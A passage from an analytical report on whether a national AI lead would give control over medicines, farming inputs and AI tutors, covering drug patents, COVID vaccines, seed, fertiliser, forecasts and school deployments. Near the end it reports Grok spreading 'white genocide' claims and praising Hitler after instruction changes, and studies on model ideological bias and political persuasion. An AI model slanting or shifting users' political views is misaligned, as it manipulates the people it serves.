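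Copying was easy in this case because DeepMind had published its method and anyone could train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists have been building since 1971. Future leads may last longer if they depend on drug companies' private data.

Isomorphic may already have such a lead. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company's newer system, IsoDDE, scored 50% on the hardest test of this kind, while AlphaFold 3 scored 23%. Isomorphic hasn't released IsoDDE for download. AlphaFold 3's low score also suggests that the open models that matched it are much worse with unfamiliar molecules than their PoseBusters scores imply.

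Even with the best prediction tools, Isomorphic has not yet produced a medicine. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to a patient by the end of July, according to IntuitionLabs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had originally expected trials by the end of 2025.

### China's share of new drugs

China is already close to the United States in the number of new drugs entering development. For 2024, Bloomberg counted more than 1,250 innovative drugs from China and about 1,440 from the United States. China had only about 160 in 2015. In 2024 nearly a third of big drug companies' larger licensing deals were for Chinese drugs, up from almost none in 2019.

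AI can't explain most of this rise, because it began years before AI could design useful drugs. Chinese companies had many trained chemists, lower costs and hospitals that could enrol patients quickly. A country that is a few months behind in AI can therefore do very well in drug development.

These figures are weaker evidence of who will control the medicines. In a typical licensing deal, the Chinese company sells the right to develop and market its drug outside China. If the drug works, an American or European company often decides its price and supply in the rest of the world. China earns money and experience but gives up some of the leverage it might have had.

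AI companies also make deals across borders. In March 2026 the American company Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, of which only $115 million was upfront.

### Patents, licences and regulators

Patents are the main legal way to stop others from making a medicine. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, generally requires members to grant patents that last 20 years from filing. A company that files when it finds a molecule and then spends seven years on trials and approval has about 13 years left to sell the drug without competition.

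AI could help a company claim thousands of molecules around a promising target before anyone else does, but courts limit how much a company can claim. In 2023 the US Supreme Court threw out two Amgen patents that claimed every antibody that worked in a certain way, because Amgen hadn't shown others how to make them all.

TRIPS also allows governments to override patents. A compulsory licence lets someone else make or import a drug without the patent owner's consent, in return for a payment to the owner. In 2012 India licensed a local company, Natco, to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. The price of a month's treatment fell by about 97%, from around 280,000 rupees to 8,800. Brazil overrode Merck's patent on the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007 and imported cheaper copies from India until it could make its own.

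Few governments do this, partly because the owner's country may retaliate. The United States put Thailand on its priority watch list for intellectual property in 2007, after Thailand had issued licences for three drugs. A licence also doesn't provide the skill to make the drug. A good chemist can usually copy a pill from its published structure, but copying an antibody or vaccine is much harder. And a country without factories has to import its copies. The WTO created a special procedure for these imports, but countries have used it only once, when Rwanda bought HIV drugs from Canada.

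A compulsory licence would therefore protect India much better than Rwanda against a foreign company that withheld a new pill. Rwanda might still benefit if Indian companies were willing to export, since TRIPS doesn't require the poorest countries to enforce drug patents until 2033.

Each government decides which drugs can be sold in its own market. The United States can't stop Brazil's regulator from approving a Chinese drug, however good American AI becomes. But the FDA has a lot of influence over foreign companies because they want to sell in the United States, which spends more on medicines than any other country. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a Chinese cancer drug, largely because the main trial had taken place only in China. Rentosertib could run into the same problem.

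### Who makes the ingredients

A country could discover a drug, patent it and still depend on others to make it. Companies that want to supply the US market with an active ingredient, the part of a medicine that treats the disease, usually file a document describing how they make it. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, found that India accounted for 62% of new filings in 2021 and China for 23%. Filings don't show how much each factory produces. The 23% also understates China's role, because about 70% of the active ingredients that India imports come from China.

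Most of these ingredients are for old, cheap drugs, such as antibiotics and painkillers, whose patents expired long ago. Other countries know how to make them but can't match the prices. AI and robots might eventually make it cheaper to produce them at home, but someone would still have to build the factories and get regulators to approve them. Until then, making the ingredients gives China more leverage over common medicines than the United States gets from its lead in AI. If China also took the lead in AI, it could have an advantage in both finding new drugs and supplying medicines.

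Even a dominant supplier can face pressure to keep selling. In March 2020 India restricted exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, though it later proved ineffective. Donald Trump hinted at retaliation on 6 April, and India partly lifted the restrictions the next day.

### Who controlled the COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent test of whether a technical lead gives control over supply. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The United States authorised the vaccine in December, about 11 months later, so the design took less than 1% of the time between the sequence's publication and authorisation.

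The trials were still fast. Governments paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was infecting so many people that the trials produced results quickly. This is the best evidence that the years after discovery can be shortened too, although trials for a slow disease like lung fibrosis can't be sped up in the same way.

American and German companies led in mRNA vaccines, which were among the most effective against Covid-19, but Britain, Russia, China and India all had their own vaccines in use by early 2021. By that October, two Chinese vaccines made up almost half of the 7.3 billion doses delivered worldwide, though most doses of those two went to people in China.

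Rich countries got most of the early doses of the best vaccines because they had ordered them in advance. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with less than 10% in low-income countries.

Where the vaccine was made mattered as much as who had invented it. The Serum Institute of India made the British AstraZeneca vaccine under licence and was meant to be the main early supplier to COVAX, a scheme to provide vaccines to poorer countries. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government held back exports for about eight months, and many African countries had to wait. But having a factory didn't always secure a country's own supply. In mid-2021, Johnson & Johnson was shipping millions of doses bottled at a South African plant to Europe.

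Overriding patents would not have quickly solved the shortage of COVID-19 vaccines. India and South Africa asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. That same month, Moderna promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but nobody else could make its vaccine at scale. Scientists in Cape Town copied it in early 2022, but only in laboratory quantities. The WTO agreed on a narrower waiver in June 2022, when the world already had more doses than it could use.

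India approved its own mRNA vaccine in June 2022, about 18 months after the first Western ones, and China did so in March 2023, after about 27 months. The scarcity that gave suppliers their power had ended before either date. Rich countries' control over the best vaccines therefore lasted about a year. Many people died because of it, but a year is far shorter than the decades that the strong claim requires.

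Even during the shortage, it was hard to gain political control by supplying vaccines. In March 2021 Paraguay's foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it broke off relations with Taiwan. China denied any involvement. Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan and received doses from India within weeks. China itself relied on its own less effective vaccines rather than depending on a foreign supplier, and never approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use on the mainland.

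## Food: seeds, forecasts, machines and land

A foreign supplier has less to withhold in farming than in medicine, because most countries already grow much of their own food on land that nobody abroad can take out of use. But farmers have to plant on time, so one who gets seed a month late can lose the whole year's crop, whereas a factory that gets its parts a month late loses a month's output.

| Input | What AI can do now | How soon a foreign cut-off would hurt |
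|---|---|---|
| Seed | Help breeders choose which plants to cross and test | Next planting for hybrids, years for seed that farmers can save |
| Fertiliser | Work out how much each part of a field needs | Within a season |
| Water | Time irrigation | Within days, if the supplier is a country upstream |
| Machines | Steer, spot weeds and spray only those | At once if someone disables them remotely, otherwise as parts wear out |
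| Forecasts | Predict local rain cheaply | Within days |
| Land | Map soils and suitable crops | Not at all |
| Labour | Give advice and do some field work | Within a season, where farms rely on migrant workers |

AI makes little difference to fertiliser and water, and foreign governments already have a lot of power over both. Manufacturers make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so much of it comes from the Persian Gulf. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and by late October the Middle East's fertiliser exports had fallen by 70% (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*). By one estimate, 29% of the world's trade in urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, was at risk (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks*). A UN official warned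 of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless Washington and Tehran agreed within weeks to let fertiliser through (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*).

The damage takes time to reach harvests. EconoTimes reports that the UN's food agency still expected the second-largest cereal harvest on record in 2026, with the main risk in 2027. Better AI could help farmers waste less fertiliser, but it couldn't replace nearly a third of the urea trade. Iran's power over that trade comes from its coastline. India has a similar geographic advantage over Pakistan because it is upstream on the Indus, and in April 2025 it suspended the treaty that divides the river's water between the two countries.

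### Better seeds still need seasons

To breed a new variety, a breeder crosses two plants and grows thousands of offspring to find the few that combine the best traits of both. AI can speed up this search by learning from plants whose DNA and yields have already been measured, then predicting from a seedling's DNA how well it will do. The breeder can then discard most seedlings without growing them to maturity. AI can also help with gene editing, where breeders use tools such as CRISPR to cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place and change a particular gene, but first need to know which gene to change.

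Bayer claims that AI will shorten breeding from five or six years to a few months, according to ETC Group's *Top 10 Agribusiness Giants* (2026). AI might speed up the design of a new plant that much, but breeders still have to test the plant outdoors. A variety that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one, so breeders usually grow it at many sites for at least two seasons. India's public research institutes announced the country's first gene-edited rice varieties in May 2025, after field trials in 2023 and 2024. The institutes themselves reported that one of these yielded about 19% more than its parent variety.

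Producing enough seed takes more seasons. Suppose a hectare of wheat needs 100 kilograms of seed and yields four tonnes, so each harvest provides 40 times as much seed as the farmer planted. Starting from one hectare, three harvests give 6,400 tonnes, enough for 64,000 hectares. Planting a million hectares would take a fourth harvest. Seed companies can save time by starting to multiply seed during the trials, or by growing a second crop each year in another climate, but even with AI, each crop would still take months to grow.

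A rival with breeding software eight months behind the leader's would therefore lose a season or two. That could still give the leader a big commercial advantage, because a farmer who has bought seed won't buy again until the next planting.

### Who owns the seed

Four companies sell half of the world's commercial seed. By ETC Group's figures for 2024, Bayer of Germany has 20% of the market, Corteva of the United States 17%, Syngenta 9% and BASF, also German, 4%. Syngenta is based in Switzerland but has a Chinese state owner. German companies in the top ten have 27% of the market, American ones 17% and Chinese ones, including Syngenta, 11%, so the country that leads in AI doesn't lead in seed company ownership. But Bayer's seed business is largely the former Monsanto, an American company, so Washington could probably restrict some of Bayer's seed exports as well as Corteva's.

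These shares leave out seed that farmers save and seed that governments supply. ETC Group, which campaigns against corporate control of food, estimates that farmers' own networks provide 80% to 90% of the world's seed and planting material, according to AgroPages. The estimate is rough, and these networks' share of the harvest is probably lower, since commercial seed usually yields more. Dependence on large seed companies also varies a lot between countries. In the United States, Corteva and Bayer sold more than half of the maize, soybean and cotton seed in 2018–20 (Fuglie 2023, *Two companies accounted for more than half of corn, soybean, and cotton*).

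Whether farmers can save seed depends partly on biology. Wheat, soybeans and most rice fertilise themselves, so their seeds grow into plants much like the parent. Crossing two inbred lines of maize produces a hybrid whose first generation is uniform and productive. Seeds saved from that crop mix the parents' genes in different ways, and a farmer who plants them often loses a fifth of the yield or more. Farmers therefore buy new hybrid seed every year, even where no law requires it.

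Laws can also stop farmers from saving seed. Companies can sue farmers for replanting patented seed (Fortune, 2026), and the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto against an Indiana soybean farmer in 2013. India's law lets farmers save and replant even protected varieties. PepsiCo sued Indian farmers in 2019 for growing its potatoes, but withdrew the cases within weeks after a public outcry. A government facing a hostile supplier could stop enforcing foreign seed patents, but seed saved from hybrids still wouldn't grow into plants with the same traits.

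### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s, scientists with American funding led the world in crop breeding and gave their results away. Norman Borlaug, an American working in Mexico, bred short wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could use more fertiliser. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

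Before that, India had depended heavily on American food aid, and President Lyndon Johnson tried to use this as leverage. From 1965 to 1967 he released shipments a little at a time to press India to invest more in farming and soften its criticism of the war in Vietnam. India kept criticising the war but did invest more in farming, which its own agriculture minister already wanted. American influence helped speed up the reforms that made India less dependent on American grain. India's grain imports fell from about 10 million tonnes in 1966 to about 2 million in 1971.

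India also learned to breed its own varieties from the Mexican ones. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin found that by 2000, more than 400 public breeding programmes in over 100 countries had released more than 8,000 modern varieties of 11 crops. This spread is a strong precedent against lasting control, but it depended on public institutes sharing seed that farmers could save. If the best AI-designed crops are private hybrids, other countries will find them harder to copy. Much of Africa gained little from the modern varieties at first, because it had less irrigation and fertiliser and the early varieties suited other conditions.

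### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

AI's clearest benefit to poor farmers so far is in weather forecasting. Older forecasting models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers that many countries can't afford. AI models learn from decades of past weather and need far less computing power to run. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested how well six AI models predicted when the monsoon would begin in different parts of India (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026).

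| Model | Developer | Can others run it? |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | Yes |
| NeuralGCM | Google, US | Yes |
| GraphCast and GenCast | Google DeepMind, UK, with an American parent | Yes |
| FuXi | Fudan University, China | Yes |
| FuXi-S2S | Fudan University and partners, China | No, though some forecasts were public |

In forecasts up to 15 days ahead for 2019–24, most of the models predicted the start of the rains in central India about two days more accurately than the historical average did. Most lost that advantage at longer range. GraphCast did worse than the historical average on some measures, and the two FuXi models sometimes predicted no start for a whole summer. The University of Chicago, where many of the researchers work, announced that NeuralGCM and AIFS consistently beat the other models. According to the paper, however, no model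 was best on every measure in every region, and there were too few seasons to rank them reliably. The results don't show that one country has a commanding lead in this kind of forecasting.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry combined the AI models AIFS and NeuralGCM with India's own rainfall records. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain why the local records mattered in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. In one region, the rains have usually begun by 26 June, so a historical average gives only a 9% chance that they will start in the following week. But farmers can see when the rains haven't started, and a statistical model that takes this into account puts the chance at 42%. Several weeks ahead, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat that statistical model, but the combination did.

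The ministry sent the forecasts by text message to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states and five languages, according to The Samikhsya's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting Initiatives for Farmers*. The monsoon reached southern India early that year, then stalled for almost three weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause and were about 20% better than the historical average by a standard measure of error. In telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions.

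The surveys don't show whether incomes rose, and Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields couldn't settle this. A farmer who expects a dry spell might plant drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year, and still be better off because they avoided the risk of losing everything.

*The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, provides better evidence from a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted less land and spent less on some inputs. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites a World Bank figure of up to $560 saved per farmer. That figure probably comes from the same trial, which used an older statistical forecast. If so, it shows the value of an accurate forecast, whether or not AI produced it.

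In May 2026 India's weather office launched its own AI forecast, which predicts the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 local districts, called blocks, in 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Other countries may soon have similar forecasts. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to help governments bring forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years. The program could win OpenAI and the United States some goodwill, but a country that runs an open weather model on its own computers can keep using it without permission.

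A downloaded weather model still needs fresh data, because every forecast starts from today's weather. Much of that data comes from satellites and weather centres in Europe and the United States. If those suppliers stopped sharing it, the model would keep running, but its forecasts would get worse within days. The cut-off would also hurt the suppliers, whose own forecasts depend on other countries' measurements.

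### Machines that someone else can switch off

Many new tractors and harvesters have a GPS receiver and a mobile data connection. The maker or dealer can track a machine, set a boundary it shouldn't cross, and send a command that stops it from starting. These controls are mainly meant to protect against theft.

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Fylyppov and Lister reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the soldiers sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but the harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. The report relies on one unnamed contact, but DW reported that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said its stolen machines had remote locks.

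The locks might not have worked for long. The contact said the thieves had found Russian consultants to try to bypass the locks. DW reports that some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian software to repair their own Deere tractors.

Disabling every connected tractor in a country at harvest time would be far more serious, and the technology for it largely exists. John Deere, which has 19% of the world market for farm machinery, has so far only stopped supplying new machines. It suspended shipments to Russia in 2022 and let its contracts with dealers there lapse. Russia still reported a record grain harvest that year, helped by good weather and by the machines its farmers already owned.

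Deere's control over repairs has weakened in the United States. In July 2026 the American competition regulator, the FTC, announced a settlement that would require Deere to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair software as its dealers for ten years. The settlement still needed a court's approval. It covers only repairs, so it wouldn't stop a foreign farmer's tractor from being locked remotely. But once thousands of independent mechanics have software that can reprogram a tractor, copies of it will probably reach other countries.

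AI makes these machines more useful, so farmers would lose more without them. Deere's sprayers use cameras to find weeds and spray only those. The company says farmers used them on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their herbicide use by about half. Farmers could go back to spraying the whole field if a foreign government disabled that feature, but they would need a replacement if it disabled the tractor itself.

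### The grain embargo of 1980–81

The United States tried to use food as a weapon in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter blocked 17 million tonnes of grain that the Soviet Union was due to import that year, leaving only the 8 million tonnes that an earlier agreement guaranteed. The CIA's *USSR* (1981), a declassified assessment, compares the Soviet imports the agency had expected with what arrived.

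| Supplier | Expected imports, October 1979 to September 1980 (million tonnes) | Actual imports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Others | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 |

Argentina refused to join the embargo. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain, but they capped their sales at "traditional or historic levels", which in practice let them sell more than before. The Soviet Union replaced about half of the lost grain and covered most of the rest from stocks, so the grain fed to its livestock fell by only 2%. Meat production fell by 3%, partly because the 1979 harvest had been so poor.

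By early 1981 the CIA thought crowded ports would limit Soviet imports more than a shortage of sellers would. Argentina's ports were too shallow for the biggest ships, so carrying the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships. The Soviet Union also paid higher prices. But its troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, long after President Ronald Reagan ended the US grain embargo in April 1981.

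The US government spent about $2.2 billion to make up for the lost sales, according to Agri-Pulse. By 1983–84 the American share of world exports of wheat, maize and soybeans was lower than before the embargo. The US agriculture department concluded in 1986 that the rising dollar explained most of the decline, although many farmers blamed the embargo, as farmdoc daily (2018) reports.

The embargo is good evidence that one exporter can't easily starve a large country that has money and other suppliers. It is weaker evidence about seed or software. A shipment of Argentine maize can replace a shipment of American maize, but seed that grows well in Argentina may do badly in Kenya, and seed has to be grown the season before it is planted.

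### One supplier, one season

A government would have the most leverage if it threatened, just before planting, to cut off a poor country that relied on it for hybrid seed, fertiliser and farm software. A hypothetical country might harvest 10 million tonnes of maize, 8 million of them from one supplier's hybrids. If farmers replanted seed saved from those hybrids and the yield from those fields fell by a quarter, the country's harvest would fall to 8 million tonnes. If they also had no fertiliser and every field yielded a third less, it would fall to about 5.3 million, a loss of nearly half. Disabled tractors could reduce it further by delaying planting.

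At $250 a tonne, buying the missing 4.7 million tonnes would cost about $1.2 billion. A rich country could easily afford that and might choose to pay rather than give in. A poor country with few dollars and small ports might be unable to import that much, and its people could go hungry within months. The supplier would then come very close to having control over that country for the season.

No country can now do this to many others. The biggest seed company is German and the biggest tractor maker is American, while fertiliser comes from the Gulf, Russia, Canada, Morocco and elsewhere. But AI could bring some of these inputs together. ETC Group points out that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva already run digital platforms that collect farm data and use it to sell farmers more of the companies' products. If an AI lead also produced seeds that yielded, say, 50% more, farmers would have good reason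 to abandon their old varieties, and local seed companies might close. Rebuilding the local seed supply would take several seasons.

Such a country could still protect itself quite cheaply against a sudden cut-off. Maize needs roughly 25 kilograms of seed per hectare, so even at yields of only three tonnes per hectare, the seed for a national crop weighs less than 1% of the harvest. A government could keep a season's supply in cold storage and pay a public institute to maintain older varieties. Fertiliser is a more dangerous dependence because it is much bulkier and harder to stockpile, but AI has little to do with who controls it.

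## Education: what it means to supply another country's tutors

A country that lost its hybrid seed could face hunger within a season. If it lost its AI tutors, it would still have teachers and textbooks, and the damage would take years to show. Vinod Khosla's argument about education therefore depends much less on the threat of being cut off. He expects the leading country to gain power by supplying services that people want and keep using.

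In his essay on the techno-economic war with China, Khosla imagines the country that leads in AI exporting "near free AI doctors, entertainers and educators". Quartz reports that he expects nearly free tutors for every child within 10 to 15 years, although full adoption could take 20 to 25. On his account, countries that can't afford their own AI would have to use someone else's, and the supplier would gain economic influence and then influence over politics and values.

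Supplying other countries' AI tutors could give the leading country lasting control only if the tutors work, the other countries can't manage without the leading country's version, and using them changes what people believe or what governments do.

### Do AI tutors work?

The best-known evidence from a poorer country comes from a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 at nine state schools could attend twelve after-school English sessions of 90 minutes each. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. A lottery among volunteers gave 657 pupils a place, and the other 671 formed a control group with no extra lessons.

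Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the control group. That would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to ahead of about 59% of it. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. These are good results for six weeks, given that the median effect on test scores was 0.10 standard deviations in a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries that De Simone and colleagues cite.

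The trial's headline figure of 0.31 is less useful, because that test also included questions about AI and digital skills, which the control group had less chance to learn. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. About 36% of the pupils with a place and 50% of the control group did not take the final test. The researchers found that the effect stayed positive even under pessimistic assumptions about who had dropped out, but leaving out the largest school cut it from 0.31 to 0.16.

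They also estimate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The upper figure would put an average pupil ahead of more than 98% of the control group. That is very hard to believe, and the estimate assumes every later session would help as much as the first twelve.

Results from other studies are more mixed. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated Stanford University's review of research on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection, they counted only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work, but neither use helped consistently. Most of the newer studies took place in universities. A few found gains that lasted between three days and a week, and none could show whether gains last for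 years.

A trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey shows how AI can harm learning. Pupils who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates who had no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers also did far better in practice, and on the exam they did about as well as the classmates who had no AI.

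AI tutoring can therefore help, especially where pupils would otherwise get no extra teaching. But the effect seems to depend more on how schools use it than on which model they have. Nigeria's results came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and anyone can now download a better model. Walker and colleagues also found that specialised educational tools don't always do better than general chatbots. For tutors like these, a lead of a few months would hardly matter. It might matter more if a future model could match the best human tutors at keeping a bored 14-year-old working, but nobody has yet shown that a model can do this.

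Khosla's AI doctors may be more valuable than AI tutors. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. OpenAI was studying its own product. The assistant only checked human clinicians' decisions, so the result doesn't show that AI can replace them. Suddenly losing the assistant would harm patients much sooner than losing a tutor would harm pupils, but the clinics could keep treating people.

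### Estonia and El Salvador

Estonia and El Salvador have both agreed to put American AI into schools across the country, on very different terms.

| | Estonia | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the agreement | The national AI Leap programme, with OpenAI and Google | President Nayib Bukele's government, with Elon Musk's xAI |
| Pupils | About 20,000 in the first year | More than one million planned over two years |
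| Published conditions | No training on pupils' conversations, storage in agreed data centres | None in xAI's announcement |
| Can the state change supplier? | Yes, it already has two and is open to others | xAI's announcement mentions no way to do so |

Estonia's programme began in 2025 and covers all 154 upper secondary schools. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built its learning app, a version of ChatGPT that asks pupils questions before it helps them. Apolitical reports that Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, and that the programme keeps testing the app against them. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

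Estonia wanted a European supplier too. The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* reports that the education ministry negotiated with the French company Mistral but judged that its product wasn't ready. The ministry said it would talk to any European company whose model met its criteria. Estonia could test another company's model against the same 19 criteria.

So far, Estonian pupils have not come to depend on the education version of ChatGPT. By March 2026 only 7,700 had activated an account, and just under half of those used it each week, or fewer than one in five of the pupils in the programme. The app had been open to all of them for only about two months by then. OpenAI says it reaches more than 20,000 Estonian pupils, but that seems to be the number who can have an account. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of whether the app improves learning, with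 results due by the end of 2026.

The programme is also growing. According to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), the original plan was to add another 38,000 pupils in 2026, many of them at vocational schools.

The greater dependence may be on ordinary chatbots. In early 2024, before the programme existed, 90% of Estonian upper secondary pupils in one study had used AI for learning. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 teachers in the programme, 95% used AI at work; most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini (Õpetajate Leht, *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi*, 2026). Having two suppliers gives Estonia some protection if one raises its prices or has a technical failure, but not against a US government order, which could cover both OpenAI and Google because they are American companies.

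AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the risks. AI Leap's summary of the study lists 12, including that prices could rise, a service failure could interrupt lessons, and a foreign supplier's app could spread values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The experts also warned that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign one. The study began in January 2026, after Estonia had made its deals with OpenAI and Google.

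The agreement in El Salvador is larger, and its terms are much less clear. xAI (2025) announced in December that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools. An executive at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in xAI, said the schools got Grok free (Martínez, 2026). xAI's announcement doesn't mention a price, so it's unclear what El Salvador would pay if the company later started to charge.

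In September 2026 Bukele said that pupils at 171 public schools with AI tutors had matched the German and Swedish averages in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The schools had taken a version of the test designed for individual schools. The World Bank, which supports the reform, cautioned that the results didn't represent the country's schools as a whole (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). Bukele later made the same point (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*).

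Even within the 171 schools, the results are weak evidence of AI's effect. The pilot also included teacher training and new teaching methods, according to Graterol's *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*. Without a similar group of schools that got the training but no AI, nobody can say which part helped. The reform began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). That was well before the agreement with xAI, so the results can't simply be credited to Grok.

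El Salvador's other suppliers include Google, which is also American, so the country is as exposed to Washington as Estonia is, and it has published fewer safeguards. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) describes the agreement El Salvador signed with Google in 2023 to modernise public services.

In February 2026, Khosla said he was working with Sarvam, an Indian company that develops models for Indian languages, on the Indian government's learning platform, according to New Kerala's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision*. If India can get AI tutors through its own company and platform, a large developing country doesn't have to import them from the leader, though Rwanda would find it much harder to supply its own.

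### Schools can refuse

A foreign company can't put an AI tutor in a public school without the authorities' permission. Even American authorities sometimes refuse American AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, had announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all pupils.

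These districts have trained teachers, textbooks and money, so they lose fairly little by refusing. A country with 80 pupils in a class might feel it had no choice but to accept a free tutor. Bans also have less effect on what pupils do at home. The Estonian figures suggest that most older pupils will use a chatbot whether or not their school provides one.

Countries have shut out foreign educational programmes before. China's government set up Confucius Institutes at foreign universities to teach Chinese language and culture. The institutes offered something useful at little or no cost, but American politicians began to see them as a source of political influence, and Congress restricted some defence funding for universities that hosted them. The United States had about 100 of the institutes in 2019 and fewer than five by 2023.

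### Do models share their makers' politics?

Language models differ politically, partly according to where they were developed. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe thousands of political figures, and then to rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Western models tended to describe people associated with human rights and equality more favourably, while models from elsewhere tended to favour supporters of a strong state role in the economy.

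The same model also often judged critics of the Chinese government more harshly when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English. Pupils in Tallinn and London could therefore get different accounts of the same person from one model. Buyl and colleagues studied widely spoken languages, so their results don't show how a model answers in Estonian.

Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often answered political questions differently when they had to pick from a list than when they could answer freely, so a single score for a model's politics doesn't mean much. The free answers are more relevant to schools because pupils mostly ask open questions.

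Khosla assumes that an American model would spread American values, but it's not obvious which Americans' values those would be. In a 2025 Stanford study of about 10,000 Americans, both Republicans and Democrats thought that most leading models leaned left on many political questions. That July, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy models with what he considered a "woke" bias. Spreading left-leaning views abroad through American AI tutors would do little to increase the influence of Trump's government.

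China's government has more direct control over what models say about politics. Its 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This makes Khosla's fear of Chinese tutors more reasonable than his hope for American ones. But such a refusal also makes the chatbot's bias obvious, at least to pupils who have heard of the killings.

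A supplier can also change a model's political slant after a school has adopted it. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. Five months later, El Salvador agreed to put Grok in its schools. Users noticed these failures within hours because they were so crude, but a small change in how a tutor explains a war or an election might go unnoticed for years.

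### How much conversation changes opinions

AI can change people's political opinions in a single conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. The models argued for a particular position, and on average people moved about nine points towards it on a 100-point scale. In part of the study, the researchers followed up a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

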